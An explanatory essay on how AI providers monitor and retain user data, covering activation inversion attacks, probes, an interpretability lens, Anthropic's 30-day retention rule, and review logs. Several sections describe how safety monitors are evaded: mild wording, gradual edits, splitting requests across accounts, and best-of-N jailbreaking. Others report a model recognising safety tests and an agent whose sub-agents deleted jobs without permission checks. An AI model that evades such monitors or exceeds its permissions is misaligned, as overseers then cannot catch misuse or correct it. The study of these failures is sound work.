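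*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* tests a slower method on GPT-2, which adjusts an invented token until its activations match the recorded ones. The method mostly gets common words such as "the" and "of" wrong and recovers the words that carry the content almost perfectly, which puts private details such as a patient's use of lithium at risk. After a wrong token, the mismatch between the computed and recorded activations jumps by many orders of magnitude, so an attacker can tell which recovered texts to trust without seeing the original.

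The clinic's case is closer to the tests in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025), which used larger open models and long medical prompts. One of the attackers the paper considers is a safety auditor who is allowed to see activations and secretly keeps them. The paper measures recovery with an F1 score, which penalises both missing and invented tokens and is 100 for a perfect match.

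| Study | What the attacker has | Text | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolaou and colleagues | Every position's state and the full model | 100 prompts of 20 tokens | Every token |
| *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* | The same | Web text, 10 tokens per prompt | 66.9% of prompts exactly with standard settings, 97.5% with the most thorough |
| Dong and colleagues, with the weights | Middle-layer states and the full model | The 25 longest prompts in a mental health collection | F1 of 97.9 with the best settings |
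| Dong and colleagues, without the weights | Middle-layer states, plus states for the attacker's own texts | Prompts of about 1,000 tokens | F1 of up to 81.6 |

The attack in the last row means that withholding a model's weights protects users less than the GPT-2 study suggests. Dong and colleagues collected activations for about 9,500 texts of their own and trained a second model to translate activations into words. The second model worked well on mental health prompts but badly on programming prompts, which differed more from its training texts. An auditor who knew what kind of customer she was monitoring could choose training texts similar to that customer's likely prompts.

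Dong and colleagues also tried four defences, including rounding the numbers and adding random noise. None stopped the attack that doesn't use the weights unless it also made the model much less useful.

Someone can learn a fact about a user without recovering the whole text. According to the GPT-2 study, earlier research found that embeddings, the lists of numbers that search tools use to represent a text, expose sensitive attributes of its content. Other work had decoded coherent text from a single embedding, so averaging the activations over a whole email before storing them may not protect its content either.

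Probes offer some privacy because each one tests for only one thing. A probe for cyberattacks outputs nothing about a patient's illness, whereas a language model reading the same email could be asked to summarise her medical history. But only the probe's weights provide this protection. If the provider keeps the activations h = (2, 1), it can later apply different weights, say w = (−1, 3) with a bias of 0, which give a total of 1 and a score of 0.73. The new weights might test for pregnancy or for plans to join a union. A stored score reflects only the test it was computed for.

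### Reading unspoken words

Interpretability, the study of what a model's internal numbers represent, can remove even the limit of one question per probe. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., Anthropic, July 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which turns activations into a short list of words.

To build it, they calculated how a small change in an activation at a given layer would affect the model's output at that point and later. They averaged this effect over a thousand prompts to estimate how the activation generally affects the output. This gives one matrix, *J*, per layer. To read an activation, they multiply it by *J* and apply the model's last step, which scores every token in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens form the list.

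Some of these words appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" while the model counted. In other examples, the lens showed that the model had noticed a bug in code or recognised suspicious search results as an attempt to manipulate it. The lens also showed "secretly" and "trick" in a model trained to write malicious code. In some safety tests, it showed "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised the test. When the researchers suppressed those representations, the model sometimes displayed harmful tendencies that it had not shown before.

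Those results make the lens useful for auditing a model that hides its plans, but Gurnee and colleagues call it approximate and incomplete. It covers only concepts that fit in one token, gives mostly unreadable results in about the first third of the layers, and leaves out most of what the model represents. A word in the list is also weak evidence of intent, because "secretly" may well also appear when a model is helping a novelist write a villain.

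The title compares these representations to the "global workspace", a theory of how the brain makes information available for reasoning and speech. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, write that the Anthropic paper changed during preparation, partly in response to their questions. The paper takes no position on whether a model has experiences. *J-Space*, an explainer on Hugging Face that repeats a small example on an open model, concludes that the result does not settle the question.

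The lens matters for the clinic's patient because its results are open-ended. Suppose the agent suspected she was pregnant but never wrote it down. A probe for poisoning plots would give only a score for such plots, while the lens might list "pregnant". Gurnee and colleagues found that a trained assistant's reactions, such as empathy or concern about safety, can appear while it is still reading the user's message. A provider could therefore learn something about a user from a reaction the model never expressed.

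Training can also change what the lens shows. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Words such as "honest" then appeared in its activations during ordinary tasks, and its behaviour improved. Most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers suppressed the new representations, so the words seem to have indicated a real change. But a developer who rewarded a model for reassuring readouts might get them without better behaviour. Developers keep written reasoning away from graders to avoid the same problem.

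### Should "derived signals" be exempt?

A provider might limit how long it keeps content but exempt "derived signals", meaning anything its software computes from that content. The exemption would cover activations, and the recovery studies show that keeping activations can amount to keeping the text. It would also cover a list of words from the J-lens, which could contain a diagnosis.

A single score from 0 to 1, rounded to two decimal places, has 101 possible values and carries less than 7 bits of information. An email of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 can carry up to about 17,000 bits, so no method could rebuild the email from the score alone. But if a log stores a score from each of fifty probes for every token, it holds up to about 330,000 bits, and its size no longer rules out recovering the email. The 2024 survey *Model Inversion Attacks* describes methods that reconstruct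 hidden prompts from a model's next-word probabilities, without using activations.

Even one score, such as "Pregnant: 0.97" next to a patient's name, can reveal a secret, just as a "self-harm" label on a named account does. *Sanitize Your Responses* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that uses activations to detect when a model is revealing private information, identifies the kind of information and prompts the model to correct itself. The classifier protects people while it runs, but a log of its labels would show whose conversations contained which kinds of private information.

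A broad exemption for derived signals would therefore not protect users, but a narrower one could. It would cover only one final score per exchange and set a date for deleting the scores. The scores would have to come from probes on a published list, none of which could test for health or other private matters. Activations and lists of words would count as content, with the same limits on storage and access as the prompt. An auditor could check much of this from the list of fields in the provider's logs, without opening any conversations.

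## Screening single requests and patterns across requests

The probes in Gemini and Claude check one exchange at a time, so this kind of screening works even if the provider stores nothing. It can also block an answer before the user sees it. But a monitor that keeps no record of past exchanges can't detect that an account has sent nearly the same request 400 times, or that ten ordinary questions together form a plan.

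To notice patterns across requests, a provider has to link requests from different sessions, days and sometimes accounts. It usually does this later, from stored data, so it may detect harm too late to prevent it.

### How weak evidence adds up

Suppose a man asks a model which file-transfer program a certain hospital uses. Over the next week he asks how that program records failed logins, how to copy folders automatically at night, and how to word a notice to staff about an outage. A technician at the hospital might ask all of these questions, but so might someone who plans to steal patients' records, and no single question would reveal that plan.

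Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to such a thief, and a thief is three times as likely as anyone else to ask each of ten questions like these. After one question, the chance that the account belongs to a thief is about 3 in 100,000. A monitor that screens each question separately never finds a higher chance than that. A monitor that combines all ten multiplies the odds by three for each question, or by 59,049 in total, which raises the chance to about 37%. That is high enough to justify a closer look at the account, but hardly enough to justify closing it.

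This calculation overstates the monitor's evidence because it treats the questions as independent. A technician who asks one will probably ask the others, since they belong to the same job. If the ten questions provide only as much evidence as five independent ones, the odds rise 243-fold and the chance is still only about 0.24%.

The provider also has to know which requests belong together. All the clinic's requests reach the provider through one access key, so if ten patients each ask about lithium and a monitor links requests by key, they may look like one customer with a persistent interest in a drug that is toxic in overdose. An attacker can also spread his questions over ten accounts, and the provider needs payment details, login locations and other personal data to connect them. Agents make this even harder. CX Today's *Fable 5’s Double Exposure* describes agents that start sub-agents,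 which start more of their own, and quotes a warning that there is little standardised way to tell who is responsible for the requests.

A provider can track a pattern across requests without keeping their text. In the hospital example, it could multiply the account's odds after each question, store the new figure and delete the question. That works only for patterns its engineers already know. If they learn of a new kind of attack in June, they can't use a running score to find out who tried it in May. Anthropic argues that detecting threats spread across requests requires keeping prompts and outputs so that it can analyse them together. This is true of unfamiliar attacks, but less clearly true of familiar ones.

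### The 30-day rule of June 2026

Until June 2026, business customers with a zero data retention arrangement could use Anthropic's generally available models under that arrangement. Anthropic decided which organisations were eligible and enabled it for each one. The arrangement covered the coding tool Claude Code and developers' direct access to the models, but not the ordinary chat product, where Anthropic already stored conversations.

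Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of the company's safety goals, describes how the change began. On 29 March 2026, staff sent company leaders an internal report on how different retention policies could improve its safeguards. By 5 May, the company had started a major project to change its practices for "certain future models". The rule took effect on 9 June, the day Anthropic designated Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as covered models. Both use the same underlying model. Fable has extra safeguards and is generally available, while only approved partners can use Mythos.

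Under the rule, Anthropic keeps all prompts and outputs from covered models for 30 days. Besides best-of-N jailbreaking, it cites state-sponsored espionage and data extortion, which it says its classifiers can detect only by looking across many requests. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an account by the security blog rud.is of the risk report Anthropic published on 14 August, highlights another threat, in which someone takes over a customer's account or access key and uses it against that customer's own systems, data or staff. Anthropic reported that it had seen such attacks and had caught several only by looking across many requests over time.

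The best reason to include customers with zero data retention in screening is that their API keys can be stolen. A bank that has negotiated special terms is unlikely to be planning a cyberattack itself, but thieves can steal its key like anyone else's, and the bank would want to know.

The rule let customers keep their existing contracts, with zero data retention for older models, but Anthropic does not offer zero data retention in any workspace (a separately configured part of a customer's account) with access to a covered model. Customers who use Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud have to turn retention on there, and the stored data stay in that cloud. On Microsoft's cloud, the setting applies to a whole subscription, so a customer with zero data retention needs a second subscription to use the new models. A clinic that wanted Fable 5 for one task would be wise to use it in a separate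 workspace, because older models in the same workspace would probably lose zero data retention too.

The clinic could therefore keep its negotiated terms for older models, but not for the newest ones. If it had told patients that its AI supplier stores nothing, it had to stay with an older model or change what it told them.

In an announcement that users quoted on the forum Hacker News, Anthropic promised not to train new Claude models on the data or use it for any purpose unrelated to safety, and to delete it after 30 days "in almost all cases". One commenter objected that "almost" might let the company keep data for as long as it wanted, and pointed out that "all traffic" means practically the entire codebase for a programmer using an agent.

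The complaint about "almost" is slightly overstated, because Anthropic names the exceptions: content its automated systems have flagged and content it must keep by law. Anthropic is less precise about the retention period, which it gives as 30 days on its page about retention practices but as "at least 30 days", with no maximum, on its page listing covered models. The promise about training also has a gap, because a new monitor serves a safety purpose and may not count as a new Claude model.

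rud.is considered the company's reasoning standard for any security programme, but expected trouble once heavily regulated customers started to leave. Businesses did push back. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported a retreat in September, although its headline overstates the change. The 30-day default stayed, and Anthropic offered eligible customers a temporary exception for their internal applications until they could store the monitoring data in their own cloud. Anthropic explained that customers had internal requirements of their own for storing and auditing such sensitive data.

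It is uncertain how much business Anthropic lost because of the retention rule. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) mentions a relatively low adoption rate for Fable 5, but its price or extra safeguards could explain that equally well. In the risk report itself, Anthropic listed its retention policy among the benefits of its operating as a frontier AI company.

### A trigger that follows the model

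Once Anthropic has designated a model, the rule leaves little to judgement and applies on every service that offers the model. If it covered only Anthropic's own service, an attacker could avoid leaving a record by using the same model through a cloud company.

The standard for designation is general. Anthropic "may" designate a model whose capabilities are a substantial step up from earlier generations and create elevated risk if misused. It added Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 31 August and the 5.2 versions on 9 November. Customers can look up the current list, but they can't predict from the definition which models will be on it next year. Anthropic has a commercial reason to define the class narrowly and a safety reason to define it broadly, and customers can't see how it weighs the two.

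The trigger also misses much of the misuse Anthropic has found. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in which people abused Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but the list of covered models includes no Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. An attacker could do most of the preparation on an older model and use a covered one only for the few steps that need it. If the older model ran under zero data retention, the provider would store only part of the pattern.

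Even if every platform applies the same rule, the provider has to combine data from all of them. Requests that customers send through Amazon's or Google's cloud stay in that cloud. Unless Anthropic can match accounts between the two, an attacker who splits his work across platforms may look like several unrelated customers.

### What memory adds to detection

The key thefts that Anthropic caught by linking requests are the most direct evidence for retention. They show that linking can work, but not how often, and they are probably weak evidence about the new rule. The risk report covers events up to 15 July, only five weeks after the rule took effect, so most of the catches presumably came from data the company was already keeping. A better test would be to give the monitors one day of data from each campaign that investigators have confirmed, then seven days, then 30, and count the detections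 each time.

*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) is more systematic, though it concerns comparison in general. It examines a service that holds several customers' records. If a user asks for her delivery address and the assistant mistakenly gives her another customer's, no reader, however intelligent, can detect the mistake from the exchange alone, because the exchange doesn't show which address is hers.

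Xu expresses this as a ceiling on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of leaks a monitor blocks and the share of clean answers it lets through.

highest possible balanced accuracy = 1/2 + 1/2 × TV

The total variation distance (TV) measures how different leaks look from clean answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0 they look identical, and no monitor can beat the 50% accuracy of a coin toss. If 40% of leaks contain something plainly out of place, such as a blood type where the address should be, TV is 0.4 and a monitor can be at most 70% accurate.

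The nine language models that Xu tested fell well short of the ceiling. When every leak contained an obviously wrong kind of value, a 20-line program caught them all without a false alarm, while the models averaged 60.9%. They improved a good deal when Xu told them what to check. For leaks that looked normal, they needed something to compare the answer with:

| What the model received | Average balanced accuracy |
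|---|---|
| Instructions to imagine a second run of the same request and compare | 50.4% |
| The customer's true record, but no instructions for comparing | 68.2% |
| A real second run and a rule for comparing | 90.0% |
| The true record and a rule for comparing | 100% |

The models were fairly old (the strongest were GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4). Newer models may use more of the evidence, but the 50% ceiling for leaks that look normal still applies to them.

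These results support keeping some records for comparison, but not necessarily every record for a month. In Xu's tests, one relevant record and a clear procedure were enough. Xu also cites Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland (2026) on attackers who spread a harmful change over many small edits to a program. A monitor that tracked suspicious links between the edits did substantially better than monitors that saw more of the history. Adding it to a group of monitors cut the evasion rate for gradual attacks from 93% to 47%. A provider might therefore gain more from better tracking than from a longer archive, although it would still need some archive to develop the tracker.

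### Flags on requests the model refuses anyway

Monitors that judge single requests may also add less protection than their scores suggest. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, points out that a flag matters most when the model would otherwise have answered. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and answers the other ten. If a monitor flags 54 of the refused requests and two of the answered ones, developers can report that it catches 56% of harmful requests, even though it stops only two of the ten harmful answers.

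Karne prepared three versions of each of 647 harmful requests, with the same aim but more or less direct wording. He tested seven monitors, including probes, and set each to flag 1% of harmless prompts. For the least direct wording, the monitors' detection rates were 1.1 to 6.4 times as high on requests the model refused as on those it answered. The model and the monitors both relied on explicit wording as a sign of harm, so they tended to miss the same requests, and adding a second monitor barely helped. Retraining one monitor on requests at every level of directness raised its detection rate on answered requests from 24% to 89%.

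The main tests used one open model, Gemma-4-31B-IT, and a provider's own monitors may do better. Still, the finding gives some support to screening across requests, where flags on refused requests become useful. An account with 300 refusals followed by one answer closely resembles a best-of-N attack. The provider could detect this pattern by counting refusals, without keeping the requests. However, an attacker who words every request mildly from the start may not trigger any refusals.

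### Why 30 days?

Anthropic's explanation of the rule does not justify choosing 30 days over seven or 90. Precedent probably explains much of the choice, since 30 days was already the usual limit at both Anthropic and OpenAI. The new rule treated customers with zero data retention roughly the same as everyone else. That is convenient to administer, but it isn't evidence that 30 days is the right length.

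The period of data a monitor needs depends on how long attacks take. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its automated system for attacking its own biological-weapons classifiers had matched or beaten the best human submission in all 24 comparisons, taking 24 to 48 hours. A criminal with a similar tool might finish within two days, and a week of data would cover the whole attempt, but espionage can take months.

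Suppose a campaign involves 24 telltale requests at even intervals, and a monitor needs ten of them in storage at once to recognise it.

| Length of campaign | In a 7-day window | In a 30-day window | In a 90-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 60 days | 2.8 | 12 | 24 |
| 120 days | 1.4 | 6 | 18 |

A seven-day window would reveal only the shortest campaign, a 30-day window would also reveal the 60-day one, and a 90-day window would reveal all three. But a 90-day window stores three times as much innocent text as a 30-day one. If the window is published, a patient attacker can also work out how slowly to go, though there is some benefit in forcing him to spend four months on a two-month job. These results depend heavily on the threshold of ten requests. If better tracking let the monitor recognise each campaign from five, a 30-day window would reveal all three.

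### Eleven months without the classifiers

Retention and screening both fail if traffic bypasses them. Some traffic is deliberately exempt, because trusted biologists need answers that a classifier would block and testers have to send harmful requests. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed an accidental gap in coverage.

*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) gives the fullest account. It reports that Anthropic began deploying models with blocking classifiers for biological weapons in May 2025. Until April 2026, those classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. The traffic carried a flag that Anthropic meant only for internal use. The flag switched off both blocking and logging, so the classifiers' records did not show what they should have caught.

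Roughly 50,000 contractors had access and produced about 133 million exchanges, an average of some 2,700 each. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated kind of attacker that Anthropic plans for. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations.

Because Anthropic had no flags to consult, it had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message that people had sent during the period for harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate testing by others. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the test transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. The company considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because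 most conversations were short.

This is only partly reassuring. Karne's results suggest that an automated search may miss mildly worded requests, although he did not test Sonnet 5. Anthropic concluded that other such gaps were now more likely. It also raised its assessment of February's risk from "very low" to "low", because its report that month had not considered the feedback platforms. Similarly, thezvi suggests that attackers may be more likely to find a route around the classifiers than a prompt that beats them.

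The review was possible only because the transcripts still existed. If Anthropic had deleted them after 30 days, it could have checked only roughly 12 million of the 133 million exchanges. This is a reason to keep some records much longer than 30 days, but it applies better to paid contractors on an internal platform than to a clinic's patients.

Anthropic could also have noticed the gap much earlier without reading anyone's messages. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that Anthropic's newer classifier system would refuse 0.05% of ordinary traffic. At that rate, 133 million exchanges would have produced about 66,000 refusals. Contractors' traffic is different and the older classifiers behaved differently, but someone should have investigated when the count stayed at zero month after month. Sending a known harmful test request through every route each day would be an even simpler check.

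Monitors that sample traffic deliberately leave some of it unread. According to rud.is, one of Anthropic's monitors for its internal traffic reads 25% of the potentially serious tool calls from common coding tools, but only 0.2% of other traffic in which models use tools. The cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating all happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. Sampling reduces the intrusion on privacy and can work for behaviour that recurs thousands of times, but it is poorly suited to finding patterns across a few requests. If a monitor picks requests independently at a rate of 0.2%, the chance that it reads at least two of ten linked requests is about 1 in 5,600.

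In another incident, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Anthropic neither logged nor monitored this employee's AI use. The agent started sub-agents that ran without permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. People discovered the agents when they noticed the damage. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

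## When a person may open flagged content

In a hypothetical example, a monitor screens 1,000,000 conversations, of which 10 are harmful. It flags 9 of the 10 harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, or about 1,000. An employee who opened every flagged conversation would read about 111 harmless ones for each harmful one.

A provider can reduce the amount of flagged content people open by running a second automated check first. For example, this check might keep 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones.

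| Conversations | Harmful | Harmless | Share that is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 999,990 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the monitor | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Kept by the second check | about 8 | about 10 | 45% |

A second check reduces the chance that an employee reads an innocent user's conversation from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. If a clinic's agent handles 1,000 emails a day, an employee would open about one a day without the second check and about one every 100 days with it. The second check also causes the provider to miss roughly one more harmful conversation in every million. A clinic would probably have a larger share of its emails opened than the average customer, because they mention overdoses and self-harm more often. Even after both checks, most of the conversations that reviewers open are harmless, so the rules for reviewers mainly affect innocent people.

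The calculation assumes that the two stages make their mistakes independently. But the second check may wrongly flag a harmless conversation for the same reason the monitor did. If both react to the words "toxic dose", the check might keep half of the false flags instead of 1%, and reviewers would open 500 harmless conversations instead of ten. Karne found that a second monitor barely helped because monitors tended to miss the same requests, which suggests that shared errors are common. A provider should therefore test its second check on conversations the monitor has flagged, since a test on ordinary traffic could greatly overstate the check's accuracy.

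The second check is less likely to repeat the first one's mistakes if it has different information. OpenAI's investigative agent, for example, can read an agent's whole history and test the evidence. As a result, software reads more about the few people whose conversations were flagged, but employees may read about fewer of them.

### What a customer learns about a review

Only a small set of approved reviewers can open retained conversations from Anthropic's covered models, and the company logs each access. Eligible business customers can receive a version of this record as a feed, which Anthropic's *Access Transparency* describes. Each time an employee views a customer's content, the feed reports the time, the employee's department, a reason code and the message identifier, but never the employee's name.

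Suppose a monitor wrongly flags the clinic agent's note about lithium, and a reviewer opens it at 3 p.m. on a Friday. The event can take up to two business days to appear, so the clinic may not learn of the review until Tuesday afternoon. The event shows that someone in the Safeguards department viewed a particular message for a "safety review". The clinic can identify the affected patient only if it has kept its own list matching message identifiers to emails. The event has no field for what the monitor suspected or whether the reviewer cleared the note.

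Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists a six-year storage period for the feed, so the record of a review can last much longer than the message.

The reason codes form a closed list:

| Code | What it means | On the list in June 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety review | An employee viewed content in a usage-policy or safety investigation | Yes |
| Incident response | An employee viewed content while investigating an incident affecting the customer | Yes |
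| Policy violation investigation | Anthropic preserved content during an investigation | No |
| Child safety report | Anthropic preserved content as evidence for a report | No |

The list is closed, but Anthropic can edit it. The documentation had two codes on 16 June and four on 22 November. The additions help customers, because Anthropic had previously used the same two codes for viewing content and for preserving it. But "safety review" is broad enough to cover almost anything a safety team might want to read. The customer's contract and Anthropic's usage policies define the purposes for which employees may open content, and those purposes are the same whether or not the customer receives the feed.

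The feed has several large gaps:

- **Automated reading.** Classifiers and other software can process every message without creating an access event. An empty feed is meant to show that no person at Anthropic has viewed the content.
- **Consumer plans.** People who use Claude's free or paid personal plans don't get the feed. It also leaves out the ordinary business chat product.
- **Partner platforms.** Customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's own managed service have to rely on those companies' records. The feed is not available on Microsoft Foundry.
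- **Services that store data by design.** These include file storage and batch processing.
- **Older content.** Anthropic doesn't guarantee coverage of anything a customer sent before enabling the feed.

Anthropic also doesn't normally offer the feed to companies that build products on Claude for their own users. Many clinics will buy an inbox agent from a software company instead of building one, and then neither the clinic nor the software company would ordinarily receive these events.

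### How a signed log works

A company that keeps an ordinary log can delete an embarrassing entry. To address this, Anthropic is testing a transparency log, which the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda defines as an append-only list of entries with efficient proofs of what it contains. The company can add entries, but it can't change or remove old ones without breaking the proofs.

These logs often use a structure called a Merkle tree. It relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints of data. Changing even one letter of an entry gives it a completely different hash. For a log with four entries, A, B, C and D, the calculation goes like this:

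1. The company hashes each entry.
2. It joins the hashes of A and B and hashes the result to get AB. It does the same with C and D to get CD.
3. It joins AB and CD and hashes them to get a single value, the root, which depends on all four entries.
4. It signs the root. The signed root is called a checkpoint.

An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. To check entry C, the clinic needs only C, the hash of D, and AB. It hashes C, combines the result with the hash of D to get CD, then combines CD with AB. If the final hash matches the signed root, C is in the log. The proof stays short as the log grows, taking about 20 hashes for a log of a million entries.

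A consistency proof shows that the company has only added to the log. Suppose two more entries, E and F, arrive the next day. The company gives the clinic the combined hash EF, and the clinic joins it to the root it saved yesterday. If the result matches the new signed root, the first four entries are unchanged. If the company had deleted B, it couldn't produce a value that would combine with the saved root to give the new one.

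For this to work, the clinic has to save yesterday's root and run the checks on its own computers. A company could still cheat both proofs by keeping two versions of the log, each consistent with itself, and showing one to the clinic and the other to an auditor. *The Architecture of Accountability* (2026), a set of slides from the open-source software conference OSS NA, describes the usual defence, in which independent witnesses check the log and make sure everyone sees the same version. Since Anthropic's log is separate for each organisation, the clinic and its auditor could also compare the roots they have received.

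### Content outside the customer's key

Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* explains how some customers encrypt their stored data with a key that they control. A clinic, for example, keeps its key with a cloud company such as Amazon, and Anthropic uses it to lock the keys that encrypt the clinic's stored messages. To read a message, Anthropic has to ask the cloud company to unlock one of those keys. About an hour after the clinic disables its own key, Anthropic can no longer decrypt the data.

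The clinic can disable the key, but that cuts off everything stored under it, so the clinic can't withhold one patient's email and leave the rest readable. In a copy of the documentation from June 2026, Anthropic warned that the loss was permanent. The clinic also can't use zero data retention in a workspace that has a key, because Anthropic requires those workspaces to retain data.

Content that Anthropic preserves for an investigation is an exception. Anthropic encrypts it again without using the clinic's key, so disabling that key no longer affects it. This prevents someone using Claude for extortion from destroying the evidence as soon as he suspects an investigation. But a clinic with a false positive on its account also loses control of the patient's note.

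The feed reports each preservation as a separate event. In June, Anthropic said that preservation always followed a human review. By 22 November, it said that preservation "ordinarily" followed a human review, but that an automated safety pipeline could also start it. Software can therefore move a message out of the customer's control before anyone has checked whether the flag was right. That seems hard to justify except where the evidence might disappear within hours. Anthropic could reduce the harm by requiring a person to confirm each automated preservation within a few days.

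The customer's key also provides a partial check on the feed, because the cloud company keeps its own record of when Anthropic uses the key. That record can't replace the feed, because Anthropic holds unlocked keys in memory for short periods, so an employee may read a message without producing a new entry.

### How the wording changed after June

Anthropic has changed its public description of who may read retained data and of what it keeps after the 30 days in which it looks for patterns across requests. On Hacker News, lebovic posted a copy of the launch version, from 9 June 2026, as *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*. Copies of Anthropic's own page from 26 July and 23 October show the later wording.

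| Question | 9 June | 26 July and 23 October |
|---|---|---|
| When may an employee read a conversation? | After a flag for "potential serious harm", or when the customer asks in writing | Through a controlled path, "for example" after a flag for "potential harm" |
| Can reviewers copy it? | Their software prevents export, copying and downloading | No statement |
| What lasts longer than 30 days? | Data that is "part of a safety investigation" or that the law requires Anthropic to keep | Data that automated systems have flagged or that the law requires Anthropic to keep |

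In June, a customer could read the sentence as a complete list of the occasions for human review. By July, Anthropic had added "for example", which made a flag only one possible occasion and left the others unspecified. Dropping "serious" also lowered the level of suspected harm in that example. The removal of the sentence about copying is harder to interpret, because the protection may still exist. In July, Anthropic still referred customers to a technical white paper for details of its privacy controls, but by October it had removed that reference from the page.

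The change to which conversations the provider may keep for more than 30 days probably matters most. An investigation normally begins when somebody decides that a flag deserves one, whereas a flag requires only a score above a threshold. Under the illustrative figures at the start of this section, the monitor would flag about 1,009 conversations in a million, but at most 18 would reach a person who could open an investigation. If the provider handled a million conversations a day and kept the permitted ones for two years, it could accumulate about 13,000 under the older wording and about 737,000 under the newer wording, of which some 730,000 would be harmless.

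Those are the most each wording would allow, and Anthropic's practice may well be much narrower. The company describes preserving content as rare, and gives the example of a reviewer confirming that something is severely harmful. Its practice may also never have changed. On 7 June, two days before the launch, Anthropic already told developers that it could keep content flagged for violating the usage policy for up to two years. The July wording may have brought the retention page closer to that rule.

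Anthropic also changed its documentation for developers. In the June copy, the two-year limit applied to usage-policy violations and malicious use. By 9 September, it applied to anything Anthropic's automated trust and safety systems had flagged. Both versions cover even customers with zero data retention or a healthcare agreement, so neither arrangement would guarantee that the flagged lithium note is deleted.

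Anthropic's public pages are still inconsistent. On 24 November, its list of covered models kept the exception for data "subject to a safety investigation", worded as it was at launch. A clinic negotiating a contract should ask which version applies and have the answer written into the agreement. The preservation events would then provide some evidence of Anthropic's actual practice. About one event per thousand messages would suggest that Anthropic preserves every flagged message, while almost none would suggest that it follows the narrower rule.

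Deleting a conversation doesn't necessarily delete the score a safety monitor gave it. Even under zero data retention, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers to enforce its usage policy. In 2025, its consumer policy allowed it to keep flagged conversations for up to two years and their classifier scores for up to seven. A clinic's staff could find it very difficult to dispute an old score after the conversation had been deleted.

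### Rules at OpenAI, Google and Microsoft

OpenAI runs its business customers' data through automated classifiers. According to the terms archived in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Enterprise Privacy*, the company treats the resulting labels as metadata that contain none of the business data, and it sets separate limits on human review for each service. For developers who use OpenAI's models directly, the terms ConductAtlas captured on 26 July 2026 allow authorised employees to read stored data for engineering support, investigations of possible abuse and legal compliance. The terms also allow access by specialised outside contractors.

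Engineering support is a notable addition because it is unrelated to safety and needs no flag. Anthropic's reason codes have no equivalent, although "incident response" might cover some of the same work. ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's chat product for large organisations, appears to have tighter limits. According to the software company Usercentrics, employees may open its conversations only to resolve incidents, to recover conversations with the customer's explicit permission, or where the law requires it. Usercentrics is an outside vendor, so customers may want to check its summary against their contract. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that, for customers with zero data retention, OpenAI says its staff can't see conversations except where federal law requires access.

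Consumers generally get weaker promises. In 2025, OpenAI said that when its systems detected a ChatGPT user planning to harm other people, a small team of trained reviewers would read the conversation and could ban the account. Under Google's privacy notice for its Gemini app that year, human reviewers could also read chats to improve Google's products. Google kept reviewed chats for up to three years, separately from the user's account, even if the user deleted their history.

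Microsoft's rules for businesses using OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud were closer to Anthropic's. In 2025, Microsoft stored prompts and answers for up to 30 days, and authorised employees could review those that an automated system had flagged. Approved customers could have both the storage and the human review switched off.

| Service | Who may read content, and when | How long content may be kept |
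|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, covered models (October 2026) | Approved reviewers, for example after a flag | Up to two years if flagged |
| OpenAI, direct access for developers (2026) | Authorised employees, for support, abuse investigations or legal reasons; some contractors | 30 days, or longer for safety |
| Google, Gemini app (2025) | Human reviewers, for safety and to improve products | Up to three years once reviewed |
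| Microsoft, OpenAI models on Azure (2025) | Authorised employees, after a flag | Up to 30 days in the abuse-monitoring store |

The 2025 rows may be out of date, given how much Anthropic's wording changed in seven weeks, but they show that "human review" can mean very different things. A person could read a Gemini user's chat as part of ordinary quality control, whereas a business on Azure could expect human review only after a flag. OpenAI's exception for developers' data, which ConductAtlas records as content "required for safety purposes", sets no date by which flagged content must be deleted. Anthropic's two-year limit is long, but it does give customers a date.

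Google Cloud's *Understanding and using Access Transparency logs* describes entries that give the reason for each access, such as the case number of a support request. Customers can look up the case and check whether they asked for help, but they can't check an entry that gives only "safety review" as the reason. Anthropic could attach a case number to each review in its feed without revealing what the monitor suspected, and let an independent auditor examine a sample of the cases.

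### What an access log can prove

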